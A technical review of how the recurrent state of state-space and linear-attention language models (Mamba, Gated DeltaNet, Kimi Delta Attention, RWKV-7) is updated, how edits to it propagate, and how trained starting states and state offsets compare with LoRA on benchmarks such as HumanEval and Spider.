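# Editing and Steering the Recurrent State of State-Space Language Models

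## The recurrent state and what happens to a change written into it

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size array of numbers called the recurrent state. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, as do several related models that grew out of attempts to reduce the computation required by transformer attention. Anyone running such a model can edit the state between two tokens and let the model continue, without changing the trained weights. The aim is to change one fact or tendency and leave intact everything else the model has read. How far this is possible depends on how the state takes in new text and how later text affects the edit.

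For each token, a vector called the residual stream passes up through the layers, and each layer adds to it. The model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Each recurrent layer also passes its own state from one token to the next. At token t, the layer receives the residual-stream vector from below and its own state from token t−1. It updates the state, reads from it, and adds what it reads to the residual stream. The state before the first token, S₀, is normally all zeros.

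As Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a transformer's self-attention layer appends one key vector and one value vector to its memory for every token, so the memory grows with the text and each new token takes more computation than the last. A recurrent layer folds every token into the same array, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. The array can still be large, and Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, put the state of one recurrent layer in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super at 4 MiB per conversation, as much as an attention layer of that model uses for about 8,000 tokens. An attention cache has separate entries for the sentence that an editor wants to correct, whereas the recurrent state spreads that sentence over numbers that also store the rest of the text.

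Editing the weights changes the model for every user and every later conversation until someone changes them back. An edit to the state lasts for one run, plus any runs resumed from a saved copy of that state. Adding text to the prompt also affects a single run, but the model has to process the text as tokens, which takes up context and changes the state only in the ways the trained model allows. A state edit sets the numbers directly. It may set them to values that no text would have produced, and training does not guarantee how the model will behave from such a state.

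### Writing and reading

A recurrent layer divides its work among several heads, each with its own state. For one head, S is a matrix with d_v rows and d_k columns. From the residual stream at token t the layer computes a value v_t, which is the content to store, a key k_t, under which it stores that content, and a query q_t, with which it reads. The rules in this family differ in detail but share one form:

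S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + b_t,  o_t = S_t q_t

The transition A_t carries the old state forward, b_t is the new write, and o_t is the head's output. Since A_t multiplies the state from the right, it acts on the key coordinates (the columns) and never moves anything from one value coordinate to another.

The simplest write is the outer product v kᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i k_j. If the state holds nothing else, a query q returns v(kᵀq), the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. For example, writing v₁ = (3, 1) under k₁ = (1, 0) into an empty state gives a state with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). The query q = (1, 0) then returns (3, 1), and q = (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

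Linear attention does only this, with A_t as the identity matrix and b_t = v_t k_tᵀ. A second write can interfere with the first. If the next token writes v₂ = (1, 2) under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one but overlaps with k₁, the sum has rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6). A query equal to k₂ now returns (2.8, 2.6) instead of (1, 2), because 0.6 of the first value is added to the second, and a query equal to k₁ returns (3.6, 2.2) instead of (3, 1). Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this, and a state with d_k columns has room for d_k of them. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that "memory collisions" are inevitable beyond that number.

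One remedy is to let old content fade. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by a number α_t between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, before it adds the write:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Its predecessor Mamba-1 has a separate decay factor for every entry of the state. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that, rewritten for column vectors, multiplies the entry in row i and column j by exp(−s_i e^{Λ_ij}), where Λ is a trained matrix and s_i is a step size that the layer computes from the token. Mamba-1 therefore fits the common form only one row at a time, with a different diagonal transition for each row. The same s_i scales the write, so a larger step size erases more of the old state and stores more of the new input. In both versions decay keeps the state from filling up, but Peng and colleagues call it "a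 blunt tool" because it cannot remove only the value stored at a particular key.

### The delta rule as one step of learning

The delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960, can make that kind of targeted change. DeltaNet applies it to the recurrent state by treating S as a small set of weights and the current token as a training example: given k, return v. The error on that example is

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

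If S changes by a small amount dS, the error changes by (Sk − v)ᵀ dS k, so the gradient with respect to S is the matrix (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of gradient descent with step size β_t gives

S_t = S_{t-1} − β_t(S_{t-1}k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The right-hand side is the common form, with A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ and b_t = β_t v_t k_tᵀ. The middle expression is easier to picture as a write of the residual, which Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) describe in *Linear Attention Architectures* as the part of the new value that the memory does not already predict for that key. When the key has length one, reading the memory with that key after the update returns (1 − β_t) times the old value plus β_t times the new one.

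Under this rule with β = 1, the second write from the example above starts from a state that returns (1.8, 0.6) for k₂. The residual is (1, 2) − (1.8, 0.6) = (−0.8, 1.4), and adding its outer product with k₂ gives a state with rows (2.52, −0.64) and (1.84, 1.12). A query equal to k₂ now returns exactly (1, 2), but a query equal to k₁ returns (2.52, 1.84) instead of (3, 1), because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. In general, a write under key k changes the result for a query q by the residual times β(kᵀq), so only queries at right angles to k are unaffected. The same holds when someone edits the state from outside the model under one key.

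DeltaNet cannot clear the state quickly because each token corrects only one key. Gated DeltaNet (Yang and colleagues) decays the whole state by α_t before applying the correction. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each key coordinate its own decay factor, given by a vector g_t. Two further designs control erasing and writing more independently. RWKV-7 uses one key, κ_t, for removal and another for the new write, with a vector a_t of step sizes. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces the single β_t with an erase gate e_t on the key coordinates and a write gate w_t on the value coordinates. In the table, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

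| Rule | Transition A_t | Write b_t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | v_t k_tᵀ |
| Mamba-1 | a separate diagonal matrix for each row of S | (s_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | v_t k_tᵀ |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | diag(g_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | diag(g_t) − κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ | v_t k_tᵀ |
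| Gated DeltaNet-2 | diag(g_t)(I − (e_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) | (w_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ |

Decay and correction affect retrieval differently, as tests on models of 1.3 billion parameters show. When Yang and colleagues hid a pass-key in 8,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet recovered it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. When they hid a number in a different text of 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 56.2%, and DeltaNet, which has no decay to clear away the surrounding text, 18.6%.

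### The rules in current open models

Most large open models of this kind are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers. The usual reason, given in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), is that attention layers can directly retrieve individual tokens, which a fixed-size state has difficulty reproducing exactly.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models use Mamba-2 for their recurrent layers. The 120-billion-parameter Super version has five Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen models have combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from version 3.5 through 3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next itself is a preview of the Qwen4 architecture and has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

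*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA in a model with 48 billion parameters, 20 KDA layers and 7 attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as "essentially a scaled-up production version" of that model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, according to its model card (Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 KDA layers and 11 attention layers (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*). RWKV-7 remains purely recurrent, and Peng and colleagues released it in much smaller sizes, up to 2.9 billion parameters.

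In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recurrent layer first projects the residual-stream vector into queries, keys and values. A short convolution then blends each of these three streams with its own last few entries, so a key already depends on several neighbouring tokens. The layer scales queries and keys to length one, computes α_t and β_t from the same residual-stream vector, and then decays, corrects and reads the state. Finally, it normalises each head's output and multiplies it by an output gate.

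Doubling a head's entire state would double S q, but the normalisation would cancel this. A change added to the state affects the current output by changing the direction of S q, so its effect depends on its size relative to everything else the query retrieves.

The Qwen Team's implementation stores the transpose of S, with key coordinates in rows, so anyone who computes an edit from the formulas above has to transpose it before adding it to the stored state.

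### How a change travels

Suppose an editor adds a matrix δ to the state just after token t, and compares the edited run with an unedited one. Suppose also that both runs go on to use the same keys, values and gates. At the next token the edited state becomes (S_t + δ)A_{t+1} + b_{t+1} and the unedited one S_t A_{t+1} + b_{t+1}. The write cancels in the difference, and what remains is δA_{t+1}. Repeating the step up to token T gives

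δ_T = δ·A_{t+1}A_{t+2}…A_T

This product includes only the transitions, not the later writes. The change reaches the output at token T as δ_T q_T, so it can survive at nearly full size and have no visible effect as long as its product with each query is close to zero.

Under pure addition, every A is the identity and the change never decays. Mamba-2 multiplies the change by the product of the α's, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. With α fixed at 0.99, about 0.7% of the change is left after 500 tokens. With α at 0.999, about 61% is left. The half-lives are roughly 69 and 693 tokens, so raising α by only 0.009 makes the edit last about ten times as long. In a trained model, α varies with every token and from head to head, so the same edit can fade in some heads while it persists in others.

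The delta rule does something else to a change, which Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, illustrates with two key coordinates. Take one row of the state and add δ = (1, 0) to it. Let the next token have decay 1/2 on both coordinates, β = 1/2 and key k = (1, 1)/√2. The decay gives (1/2, 0). The matrix I − βkkᵀ has rows (3/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 3/4), and multiplying by it gives

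(1/2, 0)(I − ½kkᵀ) = (3/8, −1/8)

The second coordinate was zero and is now negative. The decayed change is the sum of a part along the key, (1/4, 1/4), and a part at right angles to it, (1/4, −1/4). The delta rule halves the first part and leaves the second alone, which gives (3/8, −1/8). If the key had been (0, 1), the change would only have decayed, to (1/2, 0), and a key of (1, 0) would have given (1/4, 0). The fate of an edit therefore depends on which keys the later text produces. Decay factors alone cannot predict it, because multiplying a zero coordinate by any factor leaves it at zero.

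Many edits have the form δ = u kᵀ, which stores content u under a key k. For every rule in the table except Mamba-1, the law then gives δ_T = u(kᵀA_{t+1}…A_T), so later tokens change the key but not the content. Scalar decay shortens the key. KDA's separate decay factors also change its direction, and each delta-rule step removes part of its component along the current token's key. An edit can therefore fail gradually, as the key changes until it no longer matches the query meant to retrieve the content, even though the content is still in the state.

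Ramesh checked these cases on Kimi Linear by building its update one term at a time. The model read a single record followed by one of two continuations of equal length, and Ramesh compared the record's effect on the state after each. With additive writes alone, the effect was the same after both continuations, up to numerical noise. Adding decay made the two effects differ by up to 10.9%, and correcting for each key coordinate's accumulated decay removed the difference. With the full delta rule, the effects differed by 12–49%, and the same correction reduced the difference only to 8–49%. The whole ordered product reproduced the record's effect with a relative error of at most 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ when Ramesh reused the recorded inputs, so that both runs had the same transitions and writes.

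Some update rules also allow the product to enlarge a change. With keys of length one and gates between 0 and 1, every transition in Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and KDA either shrinks a change or preserves its size. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *KDA+* that Gated DeltaNet-2 lacks this guarantee. Its erase step reads the state along e ⊙ k, where e is the erase gate and k is the key, but modifies it along k, and these directions generally differ. For example, let k = (1, 1)/√2 and e = (0.9, 0.1). The change (1, −1)/√2 is orthogonal to k, so the ordinary delta rule would not alter it. The Gated DeltaNet-2 step subtracts 0.4k from it, which increases its length from 1 to about 1.08.

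Such gains can compound over thousands of tokens. Zhang, Hao and colleagues replayed a failed training run on a text of about 64,000 tokens. They kept the writes of the first 64 tokens, set all later writes to zero and held the keys and gates fixed, as the law assumes. The states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed, but the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing. In the original sequence, with its writes in place, the Gated DeltaNet-2 state overflowed at token 52,736. In a model with this update rule, a small edit could in principle dominate the state long after the edit was made. The Nemotron, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models named above use update rules that prevent this within a layer, as long as the inputs stay fixed.

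In a deep model, changing one layer's state changes what that layer adds to the residual stream, from which the layers above compute their keys, values and gates. Those layers then write different content into their own states and apply different transitions to what the states already contain. These additional differences are called forcing, and the product of transitions does not include them.

Forcing is substantial. Ramesh compared the inputs that the same later tokens supplied in two runs of Kimi Linear, only one of which had read a record. The gates differed by a median of 2.5% and the values by a median of 24.6%. The lowest recurrent layer is not subject to forcing, because its inputs depend on the tokens and not on any other layer's state. Subtracting a saved change can delete a record exactly if the accumulated forcing cancels, but not otherwise. When the model is generating text,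 a changed output can also lead it to choose a different next token, after which the edited and unedited runs read different text.

### The complete state

The matrices S are one part of what a run carries from token to token. Someone who wants to save a run and resume it later needs the complete state, which consists of

- the recurrent matrix of every head in every recurrent layer;
- the convolution arrays, which hold the last few inputs to the short convolutions (RWKV-7 instead keeps the previous token's vector, which it blends with the current one);
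- in a hybrid, the attention cache, with keys and values for each earlier token or a compressed form of them;
- the position counters, which record how many tokens the cache holds and so where the next one belongs.

Ramesh counted 80 recurrent and convolution arrays in Kimi Linear, four for each of the 20 KDA layers. Ramesh also counted 14 arrays of cached keys and values and seven counters for the attention layers. The recurrent and convolution arrays take up 41.4 MiB however long the conversation is, while the attention cache grows. An edit to S does not change the convolution arrays, so the last few tokens before the edit still affect the next few keys and values, until those tokens leave the convolution's window.

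Serving software can add further parts to the state. Ordinary decoding loads, updates and stores the state at every token, and Liou and colleagues note that the update takes a lot of computation to invert. Their ReplaySSM avoids most of the storing by keeping an older copy of the state and a buffer of up to 16 recent inputs, which it folds into the copy when the buffer fills. With Mamba-2, adding δ to the older copy has the same effect as making the edit a few tokens earlier. With Gated DeltaNet it does not, because the buffer holds corrections, β_t(v_t − α_t S_{t-1}k_t), computed from the unedited state. An editor would have to fold in the buffer before making the edit. A variant of ReplaySSM keeps two copies at different numerical precision, one for reading and one for carrying the recurrence forward, and an editor would have to change both.

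In a hybrid model, the attention cache can make an edit to the recurrent state completely ineffective. In one synthetic example, Ramesh set every recurrent matrix in Kimi Linear to zero, left the attention cache and convolution arrays unchanged, and asked the model for a hospital ward code it had read earlier. The correct code still ranked first, and its first token had a probability of 0.881.

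## Training a starting state for a task

The simplest time to change a recurrent state is before the first token, when it normally contains only zeros. Replacing those zeros with trained values can adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier (2025), in *Personalizable Long-Context Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV*, trace the idea to work on small recurrent networks in the 1990s. Current models have far larger states. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, each with 32 heads, and each head has a 128-by-128 state, for a total of 524,288 numbers per layer.

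### The procedure

The training resembles ordinary fine-tuning with a different set of trainable numbers. Young (2026), in *S₀ Tuning*, proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze all weights. Give each recurrent layer a trainable array S₀ with the shape of its state, and set it to zero.
2. Before the first token, load cS₀ into each layer, where c is a scale factor fixed in advance.
3. Run the model on a prompt followed by a correct completion, and compute the loss on the completion's tokens only.
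4. Backpropagate the loss to S₀ and update it. Repeat steps 2 to 4.
5. Save the arrays to a file, and load them before the first token of any later run.

For N prompts x_i with completions y_i, the loss is

L(S₀) = (1/N) Σ_i CE(y_i, f(x_i; cS₀)) + λ Σ_ℓ ‖S₀^(ℓ)‖²

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model f gives the correct completion a high probability. The second term, summed over the recurrent layers ℓ, keeps the starting states small.

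By the law in the previous section, the starting state S₀ contributes S₀A₁…A_t q_t to a head's output at token t. With the layer's inputs held fixed, the gradient with respect to S₀ from that token is therefore g_t(A₁…A_t q_t)ᵀ, where g_t is the gradient with respect to the output. Both expressions contain the product A₁…A_t, so if the prompt's tokens erase part of the starting state, that part gets almost no training signal from the completion.

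For Qwen3.5-4B, S₀ has 12.6 million numbers, about 0.3% of the model's size. Young's training took 20 steps and about three minutes on one GPU with 24 GB of memory, and produced a file of about 48 MB. The model runs its usual recurrence from the first token onward, so the method adds no computation per token. Training can also reach states that no text would produce, which isn't possible by saving the state after the model reads examples.

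### Prefixes and starting states

Prefix tuning, an older way to adapt a frozen model, trains a few vectors and places them before the text in each layer's input. In a transformer, later tokens can attend to these vectors directly. *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a linear state-space layer, a prefix can affect later tokens only through the state it leaves behind.

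To see why, number the prefix positions from −M+1 to 0. Starting from zero, the layer reaches the state

S_prefix = Σ_i b_i A_{i+1}…A₀

where the sum runs over the M prefix positions. The layer then processes the real text from S_prefix. If someone deletes the prefix and loads S₀ = S_prefix, every later state and output of that layer is the same. Training S₀ directly can therefore achieve anything that training the prefix can.

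The reverse holds only under certain conditions. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives them for S4, a predecessor of Mamba whose transitions do not depend on the input. Each channel of S4 (one row of S) has H state entries, each with its own fixed decay factor. Galim and colleagues proved that, if the decay factors all differ and each entry receives some input, a prefix can produce every possible starting state if and only if it has at least H vectors.

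A channel with two entries illustrates the conditions. Its decay factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and each input adds equally to both entries. One prefix input p gives the state (p, p), which cannot equal (1, 0). Two inputs p₁ and p₂ give (0.5p₁ + p₂, 0.9p₁ + p₂), which equals (1, 0) when p₁ = −2.5 and p₂ = 2.25. If both decay factors were 0.5, the two entries would be equal for a prefix of any length.

A similar limit applies to the matrix states of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Each prefix token adds one outer product to the state, and later transitions change only that product's key. A prefix of M tokens can therefore produce only a state of rank at most M, so a full-rank 128-by-128 state needs at least 128 tokens. Even with enough tokens, the frozen weights restrict which states the prefix can produce, because every head computes its keys and values from the same vectors.

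Measured results agree with the ordering. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Galim and colleagues got an average score of 68.6 from prefix tuning with a single vector and 76.8 from initial-state tuning, using a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. On Spider, where models turn English questions into SQL database queries, prefix tuning of Mamba-1.4B scored 39.7% and initial-state tuning scored 51.8%, even though the prefix had 64 vectors and the state has 16 entries per channel. The prefix's length can hardly explain that gap, so a prefix is probably also harder to train.

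RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* describes training the initial state as the most thorough form of prompt tuning, but this is true only for the recurrent layers. In a hybrid model, a prefix also adds keys and values to the attention layers' cache, and a recurrent starting state cannot reproduce them.

### An offset at every read

A starting state fades as the transitions act on it. Kang and colleagues proposed state-offset tuning to avoid this. It trains an array Δ with the shape of the state and adds it each time the layer reads:

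o_t = (S_t + Δ)q_t = S_t q_t + Δq_t

In their notation the added term is C_t h′, where C_t is the query and h′ is the offset. The layer still passes S_t, without Δ, to the next token, so the offset has the same size at every token. Kang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a trained virtual token that always stays at the end of the text processed so far. A version that needs less computation adds a constant vector to the output and ignores the query.

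Adding Δ to the state that the layer carries forward would be a different intervention, because the additions would accumulate. With a constant decay of 0.99, their sum would approach 100Δ, and with 0.999, 1,000Δ. Young also tested an offset, describing it only as a learned tensor added "at every timestep", which fits either version. Young credits the idea to Kang and colleagues, whose offset affects only the read. But Young also says the offset cannot be applied to FalconH1's Mamba-2 recurrence, while Kang and colleagues used theirs on Mamba-2 without difficulty. The equations in Young's paper do not show which version produced the results.

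The usual baseline for all these methods is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to W. For a D-by-D matrix and rank r, it trains 2rD numbers instead of D². After training, the product can be merged into W, so LoRA also adds no computation when the model runs.

The table gives accuracy on Spider's 1,034 validation questions after training on about 6,900 examples. The last LoRA row comes from Galim and colleagues, and the other rows come from Kang and colleagues.

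| Method | Mamba 1.4B | Mamba 2.8B | Mamba-2 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 39.7 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| Starting state | 51.8 | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| LoRA inside the state-space module | 56.3 | 63.9 | 45.4 |
| State offset | 57.4 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| LoRA on the output projections | 61.8 | 67.0 | 57.9 |
| Training all weights | 66.2 | 71.8 | 64.8 |

The offset beats the starting state in all three models with the same number of trained values, as expected if fading is the problem. Its advantage over LoRA is less certain, because Kang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the matrices inside the state-space module, which compute the decay, keys and queries. Galim and colleagues found that LoRA works better on the linear projections into and out of the layer. On Mamba 1.4B, LoRA on the output projections scored 4.4 points higher than the offset.

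Kang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. A score near 57% on 1,034 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, so the 1.1-point difference between the offset and LoRA in the first column is weak evidence that either is better. The LoRA score of 45.4 on Mamba-2 is particularly doubtful, because Galim and colleagues got 54.1 when they applied LoRA to the same module of the same model with about half as many trained values.

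### Young's results on code

Young's main experiment used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with tests. Young sampled solutions from the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B for the first 80 problems, ran them, and kept at most one passing solution per problem, about 48 in all. Young trained on these solutions and evaluated on the other 84 problems. All models ran with their reasoning mode disabled, so they wrote no chain of thought before answering.

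With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the unmodified model solved 48.8% of the 84 test problems (about 41). It solved 72.2% (about 61) with the trained starting state and 61.5% (about 52) with the best LoRA configuration. The next table gives the average change over 10 random seeds in percentage points.

| Method on Qwen3.5-4B | Trained numbers | Change | Standard deviation |
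|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 24 | 4.7 million | +12.7 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 48 | 9.4 million | +2.1 | 17.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 12.6 million | −15.5 | 18.9 |
| Starting state | 12.6 million | +23.6 | 1.7 |
| State offset | 12.6 million | +27.1 | 3.6 |

The rank-64 LoRA has as many trained parameters as the starting state, yet it made the model worse in 8 of 10 runs, so size alone does not explain the starting state's advantage. But Young trained the larger LoRAs with the learning rate and number of steps that suited rank 24, and one rank-48 run collapsed to 4.8% accuracy. The larger LoRAs might have done better with a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

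The offset result comes from a separate set of paired runs, in which the starting state gained 23.5 points with a standard deviation of 4.0. The 1.7 in the table therefore probably makes the method look more consistent than it is.

Both methods can also make the model fail problems it previously solved. The rank-24 LoRA lost between 0 and 14 such problems per run, 6.7 on average. For the starting state, Young reports losses in a single-seed test that varied which layers were trained. Training the starting state in all 24 recurrent layers gained 22.6 points and lost four problems. Training it in only the first eight gained 23.8 points and lost two, while training it in only the last eight gained 13.1 points and lost none. The first eight may have done as well as all 24 because a change in an early layer alters the inputs of every layer above it.

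#### A second architecture and the scale factor

FalconH1-7B runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in each of its 44 layers. Over three seeds, training a starting state raised its score on the same problems from 40.5% to 71.8%, which is effectively tied with the 71.4% reached with LoRA.

Accuracy depended heavily on the scale factor c. On Qwen, any value from 0.03 to 0.15 worked about equally well, and Young used 0.07. Falcon gained only 8.3 points at that value and did best between 0.60 and 0.70. At 2.0, Falcon's accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model.

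The optimiser partly explains this sensitivity. Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. In Young's pseudocode each step makes one update, so 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 leave each entry of S₀ no larger than about 0.02. The scale factor then largely determines how strong the loaded state is. Young suggests that Falcon needs a stronger state because its decay differs from Qwen's, but does not isolate the cause. Young also does not describe a separate set of problems for choosing c, so the Falcon score may be slightly optimistic.

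#### How far the gains extend

The benefit grew with model size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 2.6 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 44.0 points at 9 billion. The starting state raised the share of problems the 9B model solved from 32.1% to 76.1%. The unmodified 9B model solved fewer problems than the 4B model, which Young attributes to the disabled reasoning mode, since disabling it hurts the larger model more. Some of the 9B model's gain probably restores an ability that the test conditions had suppressed, and a model that reasons before answering might gain much less.

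At least for the 4B model, training a starting state does more than restore suppressed ability. When Young sampled ten answers per problem, the unmodified model solved 69.4% of the problems at least once, the LoRA model 66.7%, and the model with a trained starting state 88.5%. The trained state thus led to correct solutions that the unmodified model rarely or never found in ten attempts.

Outside programming, the effect was small. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, and both gains were statistically significant. Accuracy on Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark, did not change at any of five scale factors, tested with one seed. Young suggests that SQL queries begin too much alike for a starting state to steer them. But Kang and colleagues trained starting states on Spider that reached 51.8% to 59.7%, well above prefix tuning. So a starting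 state can help with SQL when its training data contain SQL, and Young's null result seems to reflect poor transfer between tasks more than a problem with SQL itself.

Ten training solutions were enough for an average gain of 25.4 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. With 25 solutions, the average gain was 22.6 points and the standard deviation 3.2, and doubling the number to 50 did not raise the average. The evidence for the main result is limited to one benchmark, 84 test problems, and a pool of solutions written by the same model. HumanEval may also have been in the model's pretraining data. Young cites the gains in mathematics as evidence that memorised solutions are not the only explanation.

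As a further control, Young applied prefix tuning to Qwen2.5-3B, a pure transformer, and accuracy fell by 13.9 points on average. Young takes this as a sign that recurrence matters, but the control changes both the model and the method, so it cannot show which caused the drop.

### How a fading start changes the first character

Young measured how long the starting state affects the model's predictions. The model read the same prompt twice, once from the trained state and once from zeros. Young then compared the next-token probabilities at each position using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The effect faded roughly exponentially and was down to 0.03% at the last token of the prompt.

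Yet in one run, of the 27 previously failed problems that the model solved with the trained state, 23 had new answers that differed from the old ones at the first character. The other four diverged at characters 16, 28, 32 and 36.

These two findings can both hold because a small change in the probabilities at the last token of the prompt can change the first generated token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, however narrow its lead. If two possible first tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, swapping the two values reverses the choice, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.0008.

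The percentage also makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in probabilities. If the 0.03% is relative to the divergence at the start of the prompt, the shift in the probabilities is still about 1.7% of its original size.

After the first token, the two runs read different text, so the difference no longer depends on what is left of S₀. Young calls this "trajectory-steering".

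This explanation requires the unmodified model to give nearly equal probability to different openings for many answers. That is plausible if it often chooses between the same few openings, such as code or a sentence of explanation. A slight but consistent push could then change many answers in the same way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the form of the answers rather than from better programming, and Young's counts do not separate the two.

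The same mechanism makes the method's effect hard to predict in other settings. Less of the trained state's influence remains after a prompt much longer than a HumanEval problem, and what remains will not change the model's opening if it strongly favours one.

### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Kang and colleagues found that initial-state tuning performed worse than LoRA on Mamba, but Young found that it performed much better than LoRA on Qwen. The results seem to differ mainly because of where each study applied LoRA, how much data it had, and what the model was trained to learn.

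On Qwen, Young applied LoRA only to the eight attention layers, and not to the 24 recurrent layers where the starting state is used. Results from Galim and colleagues suggest that this is a weak choice in a hybrid. They tuned a small version of Jamba, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, to turn structured data into sentences, and scored the output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. LoRA scored 19.7 on the attention layers and 37.8 on the input projections of the Mamba layers, though the second setup trained about five times as many parameters. On Falcon, where Young's LoRA did include the input projections of the Mamba-2 layers, the advantage of the starting state disappeared.

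The amount of data probably matters too. A method that can change a model only slightly is less likely to overfit when it has 48 examples, but the same restriction becomes a disadvantage with the thousands of examples that Kang and colleagues used.

Young's training solutions also came from the model itself, so training only had to raise the probability of answers the model could already produce. The Mamba models in the other study had to learn to write queries for unfamiliar databases. A starting state can direct a model toward one of its existing behaviours, but unlike LoRA, it cannot change how the layers compute keys, values and gates from a given input.

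Young also proposes that Mamba-1's state is too limited to hold a useful starting point because its entries evolve independently, whereas the full matrices of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet can encode relations between features. Mamba-1's state does have fewer entries, with 16 per channel against 128 per row in Qwen3.5. But Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by one number, so its entries do not mix either, and starting states still worked well on Falcon.

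Kang and colleagues' Mamba-2 results only partly support the idea. On Spider, the starting state beat LoRA by 54.3 to 45.4, but it had five times as many trained parameters, and the LoRA score is doubtful, as mentioned above. On turning structured data into sentences, it scored 37.2 BLEU to LoRA's 49.6. No study has yet compared a starting state with a well-placed LoRA on the same hybrid while varying only the amount of data. Such a comparison would show how much each of these reasons contributes. *MambaPEFT* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and Maeda, 2024) compared 20 ways of tuning Mamba, but not initial-state tuning.

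### State tuning in RWKV

RWKV users call training a starting state "state tuning", and the project has its own software for it. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier used this software to adapt their music model, MIDI-RWKV, to a particular style. The model has 38 million parameters and fills in missing bars of a score from the surrounding music. They trained it on about a million music files, then tuned the starting state on the melodies of 99 pop songs and tested it on 810 others. Tuning the state's 294,912 entries took about four minutes.

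They compared the result with the base model and with LoRAs of rank 4 and 32. For gaps of eight bars, the tuned state scored 0.352 on pitch similarity to the original passage, compared with 0.287 for the base model and 0.302 and 0.310 for the LoRAs. The tuned state also scored best on rhythm and pitch variety. Every version reproduced about 5% of the notes exactly, so tuning made the music more similar in style without recovering the missing notes.

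In a listening test, 28 people each ranked four versions of five passages. The original music had an average rank of 2.06, the tuned state 2.36, the base model 2.78 and the rank-4 LoRA 2.81. The tuned state's lead over the base model and the LoRA was statistically significant. Listeners heard only four bars around each gap, much less context than the model received.

The current version of this paper does not show that state tuning varies more across seeds than LoRA does, although Young cites it for that claim. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier ran state tuning three times, each time with a different split between training and test songs, but trained only one LoRA of each rank. For eight-bar gaps, the three state-tuning runs had pitch scores of 0.352, 0.350 and 0.348. For two-bar gaps, they scored 0.351, 0.332 and 0.337, and the last two are below the rank-32 LoRA's 0.341. The advantage of state tuning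 therefore looks dependable for long gaps and uncertain for short ones.

Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier also tracked the states while the model ran, and the distance between the tuned and untuned states did not shrink much over time. This may be compatible with the rapid fading that Young found, because Young measured the effect on predictions, and a difference in the state can persist while having little effect on what the queries retrieve. The music model was tuned with a learning rate 50 times as high, which can produce a much larger starting state. The distance also includes forcing, which can last after the starting state has faded.

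Two of the three tuning runs ended in nearly the same region of the state space and the third ended in a distant one, although all three performed about equally well. Training evidently does not find one particular state that represents the style. It would be difficult to tell which part of such a state does what, or to remove part of the learned style later.

### Choosing between a starting state, an offset and LoRA

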